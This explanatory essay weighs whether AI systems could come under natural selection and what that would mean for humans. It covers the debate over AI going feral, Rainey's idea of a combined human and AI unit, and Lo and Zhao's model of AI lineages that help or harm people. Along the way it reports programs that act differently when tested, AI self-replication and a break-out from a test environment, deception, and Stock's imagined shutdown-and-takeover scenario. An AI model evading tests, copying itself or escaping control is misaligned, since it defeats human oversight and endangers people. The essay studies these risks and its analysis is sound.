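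Breeding of this kind is already common. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes several of the paper's examples. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt improve the instructions given to a model by repeatedly varying them and keeping the best. AutoML-Zero started with basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered some central ideas of machine learning.

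For ecosystems, the evidence comes from much simpler programs. In the late 1970s, Tom Ray, then a graduate student in biology, learned from a stranger that a program could copy itself, and realised that mutations could make such programs evolve. According to Adaptive Software's *The artificial life lesson*, Ray took about a decade to build Tierra, a simulated computer with around thirty instructions, which was ready in 1990.

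The programs in Tierra competed for memory and processing time without a set goal. Parasites evolved that had lost the instructions for copying themselves and used their neighbours' instead. The hosts evolved resistance, and then other programs evolved that exploited the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, but cheats later invaded them. In Avida, a later system that rewards programs for solving logic problems, conflict between hosts and parasites repeatedly led to more complex abilities.

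These experiments show that selfish behaviour doesn't require biology, intelligence or anyone wanting it. They don't show how AI systems would begin to compete in this way, because the programs in Tierra could copy themselves from the start. Those programs were also tiny, whereas a large AI model needs expensive hardware, so fewer computers could host a runaway copy.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect AI to evolve faster than living things for two reasons. Developers can add what a model has learned to the weights of its successors, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles their parent built at work. AI systems could also pick up useful code from unrelated systems. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics by taking genes from other lineages.

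Boudry and Friederich cite the same kind of borrowing as a reason to consider AI less Darwinian. Both sides can be right. Borrowing makes AI less like the animals that are our familiar examples of natural selection, but that isn't reassuring if it also helps harmful abilities spread.

The biologists' main objection to the comparison with farm animals is that breeders and AI developers select for different traits. Breeding cows to give more milk doesn't make them better at escaping from farmers, but AI developers select for intelligence, and superior intelligence is a large part of why people can control animals. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that a system wouldn't need to be more intelligent than us to be dangerous. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it manipulates the behaviour of mammals.

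Imperfect control could also make matters worse. Antibiotics that kill most bacteria leave the resistant ones to multiply, and attempts to delete evolving AI systems might similarly leave those best at avoiding deletion. The three researchers conclude that people must have "absolute and complete" central control over the reproduction of AI. They propose requiring human approval before systems deploy or host themselves, tracking how developers modify and merge models, and having developers routinely test for deception.

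Complete control is probably impossible for models whose weights anyone can download, since their developers can't recall the copies. But the comparison with antibiotics applies only once systems are copying themselves with variation. Before then, even an imperfect rule can make such a population less likely to form.

### Is it enough to judge AI by its behaviour?

The PNAS paper also replied to Boudry and Friederich that people who download open models can copy and modify them, so no single breeder is in charge. Even if the original developer selects for obedience, later users may select for the ability to hold people's attention or to get past security filters.

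In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry responds that thousands of people bred dogs and crops without any central plan. Their different tastes led them to breed dogs for different traits, which made it less likely that all dogs would end up with the same selfish ones. Someone who breeds AI for cyberattacks is still a breeder, and the harm comes from that person's intentions. This preserves the claim that AI is domesticated but makes it less reassuring, because domesticated AI can still be bred to harm people.

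Boudry also denies that intelligence makes AI harder to control. Chess programs now play far better than any grandmaster, but they are no harder to switch off. However, a chess program can only choose chess moves. A system that can write software, find security flaws and persuade people has abilities that could help it escape, whether or not it has that goal.

Boudry made the case again in Quillette in May 2026, in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, and in a short PNAS commentary in July. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even careful breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their "phenotype", the biological term for an organism's observable traits as opposed to its genes. An AI system's phenotype is what it does in tests, as opposed to how it works inside, and such tests can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures.

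In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that breeders have always worked this way. For thousands of years they chose dogs by looks and behaviour without knowing anything about genes.

A breeder's mistake usually affects a few animals at a time, while a popular model may handle a billion requests. If the model fails disastrously once in a million requests, a developer who tests it 100,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure (1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰), but a billion requests would produce about a thousand failures.

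A second problem is that a system may behave differently during tests. Rainey (2023) notes that programs in Avida have evolved ways around the goals that researchers set for them. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, tried to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster by testing every mutant in a separate environment and removing those that copied themselves faster than their parents. The programs evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying themselves there, while still multiplying rapidly outside it. Unlike dogs bred by humans, these very simple programs could evade selection by behaving differently when tested, and they did so without any intention to deceive.

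Müller and colleagues worry that deception would give AI systems leverage over people. Boudry thinks current models only appear to deceive, because they continue a story as human writers would. In biology, a deceptive trait spreads because it helps the deceiver's genes get passed on, whereas a model's lies don't help it leave more copies. If developers notice the lies, they retrain the model. Boudry and Friederich add that a system would hide its selfishness from breeders only if it was already selfish, so deception can't explain how the selfishness evolved.

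The Avida programs show that this last point need not apply, because selection can favour behaviour that passes a test before anything has a motive to hide. Retraining could have the same effect if it removed only the lies that developers noticed. But the Darwinian version of this worry requires deceptive AI models to have outcompeted honest ones over many generations, and nobody has shown that this has happened.

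The two sides also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry replies that excessive caution also does harm. Boudry blames it for tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution that nuclear power could have prevented, and tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth that genetically modified rice could have prevented. Both sides still support the most important measure, a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

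If some agents did go feral, Boudry would expect a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and predators rarely eat all their prey. Boudry concedes that humans are an exception, having driven several large animals to extinction, but expects domesticated AI systems to help us hunt down feral ones. That would protect us only as long as the domesticated systems were loyal and stronger than the feral ones.

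### Which systems meet the conditions?

Whether natural selection acts on AI depends partly on which AI systems one means. Developers can give a finished model further training for a particular purpose, which is called fine-tuning. An operator can also turn a model into an agent by adding instructions and tools. Lewontin's conditions apply differently at each level:

| | Do they vary? | Do new ones resemble old ones? | Do some spread more than others? | Who decides what to copy? |
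|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model families, such as GPT or Claude | Yes, but there are few of them | Yes, through shared designs, data and methods | Yes | Mainly the companies that make them |
| Fine-tuned copies | Yes | Yes, very closely | Yes | The developer, or anyone who has the weights |
| Agents | Yes | Yes, if operators reuse their instructions | Yes, if operators copy the successful ones | Operators, or software that they set up |

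All three levels can therefore meet the minimal conditions, but people do most of the selecting. Identical copies of one model don't meet them, because they have no inherited differences for selection to act on. Selection may work fastest on agents. Copying an agent's instructions takes almost no resources, and in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, 25 rounds transformed a population of agents even though the underlying model never changed.

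Selection would become blind only if AI systems also reproduced without people deciding which ones succeed. According to The Brighter Side of News, the April paper said that no known agent could fully replicate itself. In their July reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

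Readers commenting on Boudry's essay pointed out that in 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models also broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that agents can get past the limits people set for them, which would matter if they ever reproduced without permission. It is not evidence of natural selection, which would require a population of agents that passed on their differences and left unequal numbers of copies over several generations.

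AI could shift gradually from breeding to an ecosystem as operators let software decide more often which agents to copy. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore want regulators to have a repeatable way to measure how evolvable a deployed system is, including the model and everything around it. Regulators could measure, for example, the share of new copies that no person has approved.

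## Could humans survive as one part of a combined human and AI unit?

Separate lineages, even antagonistic ones, sometimes join permanently. About two billion years ago, a bacterium began to live inside an archaeon, another kind of microbe. All animals, plants and fungi consist of cells that descend from the pair. Biologists call this a transition in individuality, because units that once reproduced separately became parts of one reproducing whole. A few biologists now ask whether people and AI systems could join in a similar way, in which case humanity would survive as part of something larger, as the bacterium did.

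### What became of the bacterium

The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy. According to *Evolution and maintenance of mtDNA gene content across eukaryotes*, their ancestor had all the genes a free-living organism needs and may have begun as a parasite that took energy from its host.

Bacteria today typically have thousands of protein genes. The most gene-rich mitochondria known have kept 66, as Chen, Stefely and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes across the tree of life*. Human mitochondria have kept only 13, along with 24 genes for RNA molecules that help build proteins, according to *Mitochondria and Epigenetic Regulation*. A bacterium with 3,000 protein genes would have to lose more than 99% of them to end up with 13.

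Some of these genes disappeared because the host already had genes that did the same work. Others moved into the nucleus, the compartment that holds the cell's main DNA. Genes in the nucleus now code for about 99% of the proteins in human mitochondria.

Most of this happened early. *Mitochondrial genomes revisited* infers that mitochondria in the last common ancestor of all complex cells, about 1.8 billion years ago, had at least 69 protein genes of their own. Chen and colleagues estimate that those mitochondria used about 1,438 proteins. If both figures are right, the nucleus already coded for up to 95% of those proteins.

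The archaeon's line fared much better. Tobiasson, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis*, found that its group contributed most of the core systems of complex cells, while the bacterium's group contributed mainly to energy supply. The bacterium's descendants can lose even that role. Chen and colleagues note that one single-celled species, *Monocercomonoides exilis*, appears to have lost its mitochondria entirely.

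### Why shared reproduction matters

The biologist Queller compares two kinds of union in *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*. In a fraternal union, relatives stay together, like the cells of a body. In an egalitarian union, unrelated partners come together, like the archaeon and the bacterium that formed the first eukaryotic cell.

Kinship limits conflict in a fraternal union. Skin cells, for example, leave no lasting descendants, but they share their genes with the body's eggs and sperm, so they spread those genes by helping the body. Unrelated partners lack this reason to cooperate, and according to Queller, mutual dependence controls their conflicts. A union of humans and AI would be egalitarian because the partners are unrelated. The term "egalitarian" describes reproduction better than power, since both partners keep reproducing but one may control the other.

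A partner that depends on its host may still exploit it. Their interests coincide fully only if neither can reproduce without the other, because anything that reduces the host's number of offspring then reduces its partner's too. More generally, Bourke (2023) explains in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* that conflict arises when different parties would pass on more of their genes under different outcomes. Even mitochondria could compete with each other if a child inherited them from both parents, and inheritance from one parent limits this conflict.

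Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, model such partnerships mathematically. A symbiont lives in close association with a host. Selection among the symbionts inside a host favours those that take more for themselves, while selection among hosts favours those with helpful symbionts. In most of the modelled conditions, exploitative symbionts prevail.

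The simplest version of the model leaves out any effect of the symbionts on their hosts, so it isolates the pull towards selfishness. If mutations are equally common in both directions, the share of the symbionts' genetic sites with the unselfish variant settles at

e⁻ˣ / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = 2β(K + 2Nm).

Here β is the advantage of one selfish variant, K is the number of symbionts per host, N is the number of hosts, and m is the chance that a host takes in an outside symbiont each generation. Suppose β is 0.0001, K is 1,000 and N is 100,000. If symbionts pass only from parent to offspring (m = 0), the unselfish share is 45%, close to the 50% expected by chance. If every host takes in one outsider per generation (m = 1), it falls to practically zero. Selection favours selfish symbionts more effectively when symbionts move between hosts more easily.

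Passing a symbiont only from parent to offspring can align its interests with its host's, but Lynch and colleagues find that this fails when the host population is too small. People mostly get AI from companies rather than from their parents. A company offers the same model to millions of unrelated users, so the model's success hardly depends on how any one family does.

### Three routes to a combined unit

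Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist, has developed the idea of a human and AI union since 2023, partly with the biologist Michael Hochberg. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, distinguishes three routes, which differ in what reproduces:

| Route | What reproduces? | What does the next generation inherit? | Is the composite a new unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting AI infrastructure | Only the humans | Human genes, and a society arranged around the AI | No |
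| AI lineages in partnership with humans | Humans and AI systems, at first separately | Genes on one side, code on the other | Yes, if the partners become reliably coupled |
| AI passed from parents to children | The human and AI pair | The parents' genes and a version of their AI | Yes |

Current language models broadly fit the infrastructure route. They don't reproduce, but developers retrain them and keep the improvements. Such a system could still affect human evolution. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) notes that AI already influences whom people choose as partners and what careers they can have. People who work well with AI might therefore have more children, and over many generations the population could become better suited to it.

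In a 2025 essay excerpted in Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg imagine a combined human and AI system that spans the whole world. But selection requires competing variants, and a single worldwide system would have no rivals. Bownds describes a version in which different cultures, each combined with its own AI, compete. Even then, a culture and its AI wouldn't become a new evolutionary unit unless they left offspring that resembled them.

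Rainey mentions a borderline case in which institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system. Human reproduction would then depend on the AI, even though the AI never reproduced.

Humans and AI could form a combined unit only if the AI can evolve. Rainey expects conflicts like those in biological partnerships, and thinks the partners would need ways to punish cheats or choose better partners. These conflicts would probably be worse for humans because AI systems could reproduce and mutate far faster than people. Lynch and colleagues find that symbionts are more likely to exploit their hosts if they reproduce or mutate faster.

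When parents pass an AI on to their children, the human and AI pair reproduces through human births. In Rainey's view, this is the clearest candidate for a new unit, because the pairs then form a line of descent from parent to child.

### Lineages that escape their makers

The bacterium and the archaeon had evolved separately before they met, whereas people make AI. Rainey calls a transition autogenic if a lineage produces the new component itself and later absorbs it into its system of reproduction.

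Something that comes from within a lineage may also harm it. Each transmissible cancer began as ordinary body cells in one animal. Those cells escaped the controls that stop cells from multiplying, and their descendants now spread from animal to animal as living cells. These cancers infect dogs, Tasmanian devils, and bivalve shellfish. They descend from their hosts' own species but evolve independently of their hosts and harm them. An AI system that copied itself without permission could be similar, since its human origin wouldn't give it any stake in our survival.

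Rainey also describes an outcome other than escape. In experiments, mutant microbes that had exploited a simple group of cells went on, under the right conditions, to found new groups, and so became part of how the group reproduced.

### A child who inherits an AI

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of the inheritance route. A law requires everyone to have an AI device, and each newborn gets a new one with the contents of the parents' devices copied onto it. The AI doesn't have to enter anyone's body or genes. Parents already do something similar when they hand down a phone with their apps and subscriptions on it.

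Selection could then act on the pair in three steps:

1. Pairs differ, because people have different genes and each AI has learned from a different user.
2. A child's pair resembles its parents' pairs, because the child inherits both genes and a copy of an AI.
3. Some pairs raise more children than others, partly because of the AI's advice about partners, health and money.

Suppose children inherit only their mother's AI, and women with one version raise 2.2 children on average while other women raise 2. If 1% of women have that version at first, most women will have it after 49 generations, or about 1,200 years at 25 years per generation. Companies redesign AI far faster than that.

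The version spreads only if children keep what they inherit. If about 9% of its young users switched to another version each generation, and nobody switched to it, the losses would cancel its advantage (1.1 × 0.91 ≈ 1). People replace phones and apps every few years, so without a strict law, selection on the pair would probably be too weak to matter.

Rainey expects the law to eventually become unnecessary, as people and their AI systems come to depend on each other. The evidence is an experiment with two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. The experimenters grew them together in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours, they discarded 30 of the mixtures and used each of the other 30 to start two new ones. When they chose mixtures at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over after 35 rounds. When they chose the mixtures with the most even balance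 of red and green, both strains persisted.

So selection among pairs can overcome competition within them. But the experimenters selected pairs throughout the experiment, so it doesn't show that the partners would stay together without that selection. Rainey relies on mathematical models for that step. The models are encouraging, but they concern microbes, which can't choose to replace their partners as a person could by buying a different AI.

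The example also shows that such selection would favour an AI that made its users miserable but got them to raise large families over one that made them happy with one child. Rainey is most concerned that a government or a political or religious group could deliberately write its own aims into what every child inherits.

One objection is that people have always handed down tools, yet nobody thinks a carpenter and a hammer form a new individual. Rainey replies that AI learns from its user and responds immediately, so the two can come to depend on each other much faster. That difference is real, but it could also weaken the case. An AI that adapts quickly to a child may soon have little in common with the one the parents used, and selection works only if the resemblance lasts across generations.

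### Businesses that leave descendants

Rainey's other example is about businesses, which vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. Suppose an AI system contained all of a company's routines, accumulated knowledge, training methods and ways of making decisions. Someone could copy the system and set it to work in another city, where it would recruit new staff and run a business much like the original. Franchises already do part of this with manuals and training courses.

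Competition could then favour the combinations of a business and an AI that most reliably produced similar businesses. This could happen much faster than in families. If every business founded one copy of itself every five years, a single business would become 32 within one human generation of 25 years.

Here the business is the unit that reproduces. Rainey expects that such companies would select, train and keep people according to how well they complied with the AI's routines. In the family example, the AI's spread at least depends on children being born, whereas a business could spread even if its employees had no children, and without any employees if robots became cheaper. Businesses are therefore a more plausible route to a new unit than families, and they give humans less protection.

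### Which partner would govern?

In earlier transitions, the parts gradually lost their independence. Genes on a chromosome no longer copy themselves separately, and most cells in a body leave no lasting descendants. Rainey argues that the partner that starts a union need not end up controlling it. Control would go to whichever partner was best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and the flow of information. Humans could end up like mitochondria, in "an essential but subordinate role". Having made AI wouldn't protect us, because selection on the combined unit depends on what each part does now, regardless of its origin.

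That doesn't mean AI would take control. In the case Rainey relies on most, the newcomer, a bacterium, became the subordinate partner. Researchers still debate the order of events, but Chen and colleagues conclude that the host, an archaeon, already had a nucleus and an internal skeleton when the bacterium arrived. Humans already had a complex society when AI arrived, so by this measure we resemble the archaeon. Rainey compares us to the bacterium because AI, like the nucleus, is good at handling information. Both comparisons are reasonable, so we can't use the history of the cell to predict which partner would govern.

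Mitochondria lost control as the nucleus took over their functions one by one and they came to depend on it. People who let AI remember, plan and decide for them could become dependent in a similar way, but much faster. A skill can disappear in one generation if children don't learn it, whereas genes take many generations to disappear from a population.

Losing abilities could also make people easier to control. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, observe that parts have repeatedly become simpler during major transitions. Intelligent parts may be more useful to the whole, but they are harder to control than simple ones. If that also held for a union of humans and AI, our intelligence would be a reason both to keep us and to restrict us.

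### The hopeful accounts

Hochberg is less worried. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's announcement of the 2025 essay, Hochberg calls such a transformation "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of life. That is true of the combined organism, but people who value their independence would want to know what happened to the organisms that joined to form it. A cell is more complex than the bacterium that joined it, yet the bacterium's line lost nearly all its genes.

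The biophysicist and writer Gregory Stock thinks AI would have little reason to get rid of us. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (2026), he argues that machines would prefer the cold vacuum of space to our wet planet, and that people already serve AI well by working tirelessly to give it more chips and electricity.

Stock also describes how an AI could get rid of us. It would spend a century helping people and becoming part of everything they do, then switch itself off without warning. Power, water, transport and communication would fail, and Stock imagines 95% of the population dead within months. The AI would then restart and take over the intact machinery. Stock doesn't expect this to happen, but the story shows how a comfortable dependence on AI could make people easy to eliminate.

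An AI could switch off its human partners and continue only if it could restart without them, even though they couldn't live without it. In a fully combined unit, neither partner could continue alone, so switching off the humans would end the AI's lineage too. Mitochondria have this protection in nearly all complex cells. Humans would have it only if AI systems continued to need them, and robots that can run factories and power stations would gradually remove that need.

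*Instrumental succession* goes further than Stock by describing the merger of humans and AI as already under way, since language models consist of patterns from human thought. But learning from people gives AI something in common with us without tying its reproduction to ours.

### Is any of this a transition?

Wilmsen and Kost (2026) write in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* that a completed transition requires that the parts can reproduce only within the whole and that selection acts on the whole instead of on each part separately. Many partnerships never complete this transition. For example, the microbes in a biofilm, a slimy layer of cells on a surface, work closely together but regularly separate and form new groups.

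People and AI systems currently fail this test because people have children without AI, and companies copy AI systems without anyone having a child. Relying heavily on a chatbot doesn't change this. The article on Open Forum concludes that present trends in AI, such as systems growing more complex or working in teams, aren't yet evidence of a major transition, because similar changes happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution. But a lasting symbiosis of people and machines would count as a major transition.

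Rainey's claims have become more cautious. In 2023 Rainey called such unions "imminently realizable". The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) says the latest paper doesn't predict a transition and only sets out how people could recognise one. This narrower claim is easier to defend, since nobody has yet observed a human and AI pair that reproduces as a unit. The proposal is still useful because a transition could be hard to notice as it happened. Each step might look like a better product or a sensible rule, and people would still think of AI as a tool.

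### What people would keep

Human bodies would probably survive a union in which AI passes from parents to children. The AI would spread only when people had children, so a version that stopped its users from having any would disappear with them. Queller's comparison of fraternal unions, which join members of the same kind, with unions of different kinds gives another reason for hope. In fraternal unions, some members can give up reproduction because others reproduce for them, as a queen bee does for her workers. Partners of different kinds can't reproduce for each other, so both have to keep reproducing.

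But this protects human reproduction in general, not each person's freedom to have children. The composite would need some people to have children, but it might not need any particular person to. Mitochondria still divide, but the cell controls their division. If a system decided who could become a parent, humanity would continue to exist, but people would lose one of the choices they care about most.

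People might also keep their own minds. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that forming one evolutionary unit would not be enough to make humans and AI one thinking individual. A beehive reproduces as a unit, although each bee has its own brain. People inside a human and AI unit could likewise keep having separate thoughts and feelings, and could be happy or miserable.

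Humans in a combined unit would be more likely to lose their independence than anything else. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that Rainey and Hochberg want people to steer the relationship so that humans and AI cooperate while humans keep their agency. These two aims may conflict, because a union is stable when neither partner can leave. Mitochondria, for example, lost the ability to leave when they lost their genes. People can still leave a partnership that harms them as long as they can grow food, raise children and run a society without AI.

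## Would AI's dependence on humans keep humans alive?

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863, Samuel Butler predicted that machines would treat us kindly because they would need us for helping them reproduce, feeding them, "setting them right when they are sick", and turning their remains into new machines. He thought we would become to them what horses and dogs are to us, and would probably be better off than in our present "wild state".

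The rest of the letter is gloomier. Butler noted that machines already helped make other machines, and he thought they might eventually develop reproductive organs, since people had an interest in giving them some. He ended the letter by calling for "war to the death" against machines of every sort.

Butler's comparison with farm animals is also weaker than it looks, because farmers need chickens and many chickens still live badly. A farmer who spends extra money on the chickens' comfort can lose business to one who doesn't, even though both need chickens equally. Likewise, AI systems could all need humans without any one of them gaining from looking after us.

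AI's need for humans may also end. Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, urged people to start shaping artificial organisms early, because they could become either a disaster or humanity's most beautiful creation. Computer viruses already existed, but people had to write them. Farmer and Belin compared this with symbiosis, in which one species redesigns another to the advantage of both, much as engineers keep improving cars. They expected that the products could later take control of their own design and become "self-modifying, autonomous tools".

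### How helping humans could pay

In Lo and Zhao's model of Butler's idea, the basic unit is the AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power sufficient to run one copy of a standard model. Instances that share a heritable way of behaving, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. An AI generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year. A human generation of 25 to 30 years therefore spans 25 to 120 AI generations.

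In each generation, an AI instance earns resources, such as revenue and attention, which are used to make new instances. A self-directed instance uses all its resources to copy itself. An aligned instance puts some of its resources into a service to humans, such as public health work, so it makes fewer copies. "Aligned" here describes only an instance's behavior, regardless of its goals.

If nothing else happened, selection would eliminate the aligned instances. A larger or more capable human population can support more AI, but it supports the self-directed lineages just as well. A lineage that helps humans supplies all the resources for that help but shares the benefit with its competitors.

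In the model, the risk of disaster can rescue alignment. Instances of one lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure could hit all of them at once. Lo and Zhao mention the roughly 10,000 AI agents that OpenAI ran simultaneously on a famous mathematical problem in September 2026. After such a failure, the instances need someone to restore them. If people prefer to restore instances that have helped them, then helping people works like insurance, because it is a small disadvantage in normal times but makes an instance more likely to be restored after a disaster.

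Insurance of this kind requires people to restore aligned instances more often than self-directed ones, a condition Butler overlooked. If they restore both equally often, selection favours giving people no help, however badly the AI systems need them.

### How much help selection favours

The formula for the favoured amount of help uses these symbols:

- **f** is the share of a lineage's instances that are aligned when the lineage grows as fast as possible in the long run.
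- **p** is the chance of a shared failure in any one AI generation.
- **c** is the cost of helping, as a fraction of an instance's resources in a normal generation.
- **s** is the targeting accuracy, the chance that people restore an aligned instance after a failure. They restore a self-directed one with chance 1 − s.
- **r** is the difference between those two chances, so r = 2s − 1.
- **hH** is the number of instances that survive into the next generation for each one that people restore.
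- **hA** is the number that survive for each instance without any human help.

When people offer restoration and no other reward, and s is above one half, the favoured share is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r.

If the result is below 0, the share is 0, and if it is above 1, the share is 1.

Lo and Zhao call p/c the hedge. It is larger when failures are common and helping takes little, just as insurance is more attractive when fires are common and premiums are low. The term with 1 − s is leakage, which occurs when people restore self-directed instances by mistake, so that those instances are insured without having helped. The term with hA/hH is substitution, which occurs because a lineage that can restore itself needs less human help.

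Suppose, as an illustration and not an estimate, that a failure occurs in 2% of generations (p = 0.02), helping uses 5% of an instance's resources (c = 0.05), and people restore 90% of aligned instances (s = 0.9, so r = 0.8). If the lineage can't restore itself at all, the hedge is 0.4 and the leakage is about 0.12, so the favoured share is about 0.28.

Selection would favour a mixture because growth compounds, so a lineage can't make up for a near-total loss just by doing slightly better in normal generations. The table follows three lineages with these inputs through 49 normal generations and one failure, and compares their sizes with that of the wholly self-directed lineage.

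| Aligned instances | Relative size before the failure | Instances that people restore | Relative size after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| 28% | 0.50 | 32% | 1.62 |
| All | 0.08 | 90% | 0.73 |

When disaster strikes, the mixed lineage is only half as large as the self-directed one, but people restore more than three times the share of it. The fully aligned lineage has grown too little by then for even a 90% restoration to make up the difference.

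Small changes can remove the incentive to help. If the lineage's own capacity is a tenth of the human one (hA/hH = 0.1), the favoured share falls to about 0.16, and it reaches zero at a ratio of about 0.23. If the lineage can't restore itself at all, selection favours help only when targeting accuracy exceeds about 0.78. Even perfect targeting of a wholly dependent lineage would give a share of only 0.4, because the share can't exceed p/c.

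Rewarding help in normal times works much better. If people also give the instances they favour a reward worth at least c/r of an instance's normal resources (6.25% in the example), aligned instances do at least as well as self-directed ones in normal times and better after a failure. Selection then favours full alignment, even in a lineage that can restore itself. A customer who pays for useful services and cancels the others does something similar. But the reward is a share of each instance's normal resources, so the total grows with the AI population. People must also continue to have something that AI systems can use.

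### Why some help may not be enough

Selection could favour some help and still leave humans in decline. Lo and Zhao write the growth rate of the human population per human generation as

γ + Λ(ν)[fβ₊ − (1 − f)β₋].

Here γ is the rate at which the human population would grow without AI, β₊ is the benefit of aligned activity, and β₋ is the harm of self-directed activity. ν is the number of AI instances per human, and Λ(ν) is human exposure to AI, which rises with ν.

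Suppose that help and harm are equally strong per unit, with γ, β₊ and β₋ all 0.1. At the favoured aligned share of 0.28, most AI instances are self-directed, so AI's net effect is harmful. Humans' own growth outweighs the harm while AI is scarce, but their numbers start to fall once exposure passes a little over 2.2. If exposure can grow without limit, humans avoid an eventual decline only if the aligned share is above one half. No amount of targeting would raise it that far in the example, because restoration alone can't push the share above 0.4.

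Limiting exposure makes survival easier. If exposure were capped at 2, for example because people kept AI out of large parts of their lives, the required share would fall from 50% to 25%, and the lineage in the example would just meet it. With unlimited exposure, a share of 28% would be enough only if each unit of aligned activity did at least 2.6 times as much good as a unit of self-directed activity did harm.

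### AI that can restore itself

The most reassuring result is Lo and Zhao's proof that human numbers can't dwindle to zero if AI can't restore itself at all, provided that exposure has an upper limit and that the human capacity to restore AI disappears as humans do. As humans decline, they can restore less AI, so each failure destroys more of it, and the smaller AI population does less harm. In one of their simulations, humans decline, the AI population collapses, humans recover, and AI starts to grow again.

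This protection is much bleaker than the one Butler imagined. Humans recover only because the machines break down, not because the machines treat them kindly. The mathematics also allows the human population to become arbitrarily small without reaching zero, but a real population of a few hundred could die out from disease or bad luck before the AI failed.

Almost complete dependence may protect humans little better than independence, because very little self-restoration is enough to remove the protection. Suppose a lineage grows by 10% in each normal generation and suffers a failure in one generation out of every 50. The 49 normal generations multiply it by about 107, so if just 2% of its instances survive the failure without human help, it still doubles every 50 generations. That could easily outpace human growth. If hH is 1, the favoured aligned share falls only slightly, to about 0.25,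 but human numbers now decline towards zero if help and harm are equal and exposure has no limit.

Selection can also favour more autonomy, where a lineage spends its resources on its own backups instead of on helping people. In the example, when hH is 1, each unit of resources spent on helping people yields 16 units of restoration (r × hH/c). Once a unit spent on backups yields more than that, selection favours spending everything on backups, and the aligned share drops straight to zero.

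Dependence can also weaken without new technology. If people have a fixed amount of restoration to give, each AI instance gets less as the AI population grows. In a lineage with hA/hH at 0.1, selection would favour no help after the AI population had grown only about 2.3-fold. This applies to scarce resources such as engineers' time or replacement chips, but not to software repairs, since one patch can restore every copy.

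Where AI can grow on its own and humans' capacity to restore it rises with their numbers, the outcome can depend on luck. More humans can offer more restoration, which favours more help from AI, which lets the human population grow further. A decline in human numbers reinforces itself in the same way. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 sequences of failures from a single starting point, and the outcome favoured humans within ten human generations in 52% of them. In one run that went well for humans, the AI population suffered five failures in the first human generation, while in another that went badly it suffered only one, so AI became abundant before selection favoured enough help.

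### Who bothers to check?

Finding out which AI systems are helpful takes effort. If everyone benefits equally from the result, people who skip the checking do better than people who do it. Lo and Zhao model this with two hereditary types of human, one that restores AI selectively but grows more slowly for doing so, and one that restores it indiscriminately. When the benefits are fully shared, selection eliminates the careful type, and the incentive for AI to help disappears with it.

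Careful people can persist if they keep enough of the benefit for themselves, but only if there are enough of them at the start. In the worked example, careful people are 90% accurate and everyone else chooses at random. At least 69% of people must then be careful before selection favours any help, because below that share careful people spend effort on checking and get no benefit from it.

This part of the model is hard to take literally. People don't inherit a fixed tendency to evaluate AI, and a tendency that spread over human generations would spread far too slowly to keep up with AI. But people also free-ride within a lifetime. Few customers test their own food for bacteria, because their taxes pay for inspectors. A government could pay for AI evaluation in the same way, and it would then matter much less whether each person evaluated AI themselves.

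People might also lose the ability to manage without AI. Lo and Zhao consider a population in which independence from AI reduces a person's growth in normal times but lets them survive when AI systems fail. Selection favours an independent share equal to the chance of a failure divided by the proportion by which independence reduces growth. If failures occur in 10% of human generations and independence reduces growth by 30%, the share is a third. As AI becomes more reliable, fewer people remain who could do without it, and the penalties that humans can impose on it become weaker.

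### Penalties and imperfect evaluation

People can restore the AI systems they like and refuse to deploy, fund or copy those they judge to be self-directed. In Lo and Zhao's model, this refusal is a penalty that reduces the number of copies an instance leaves. If people always judged correctly, any penalty larger than the loss from helping would make helping worthwhile.

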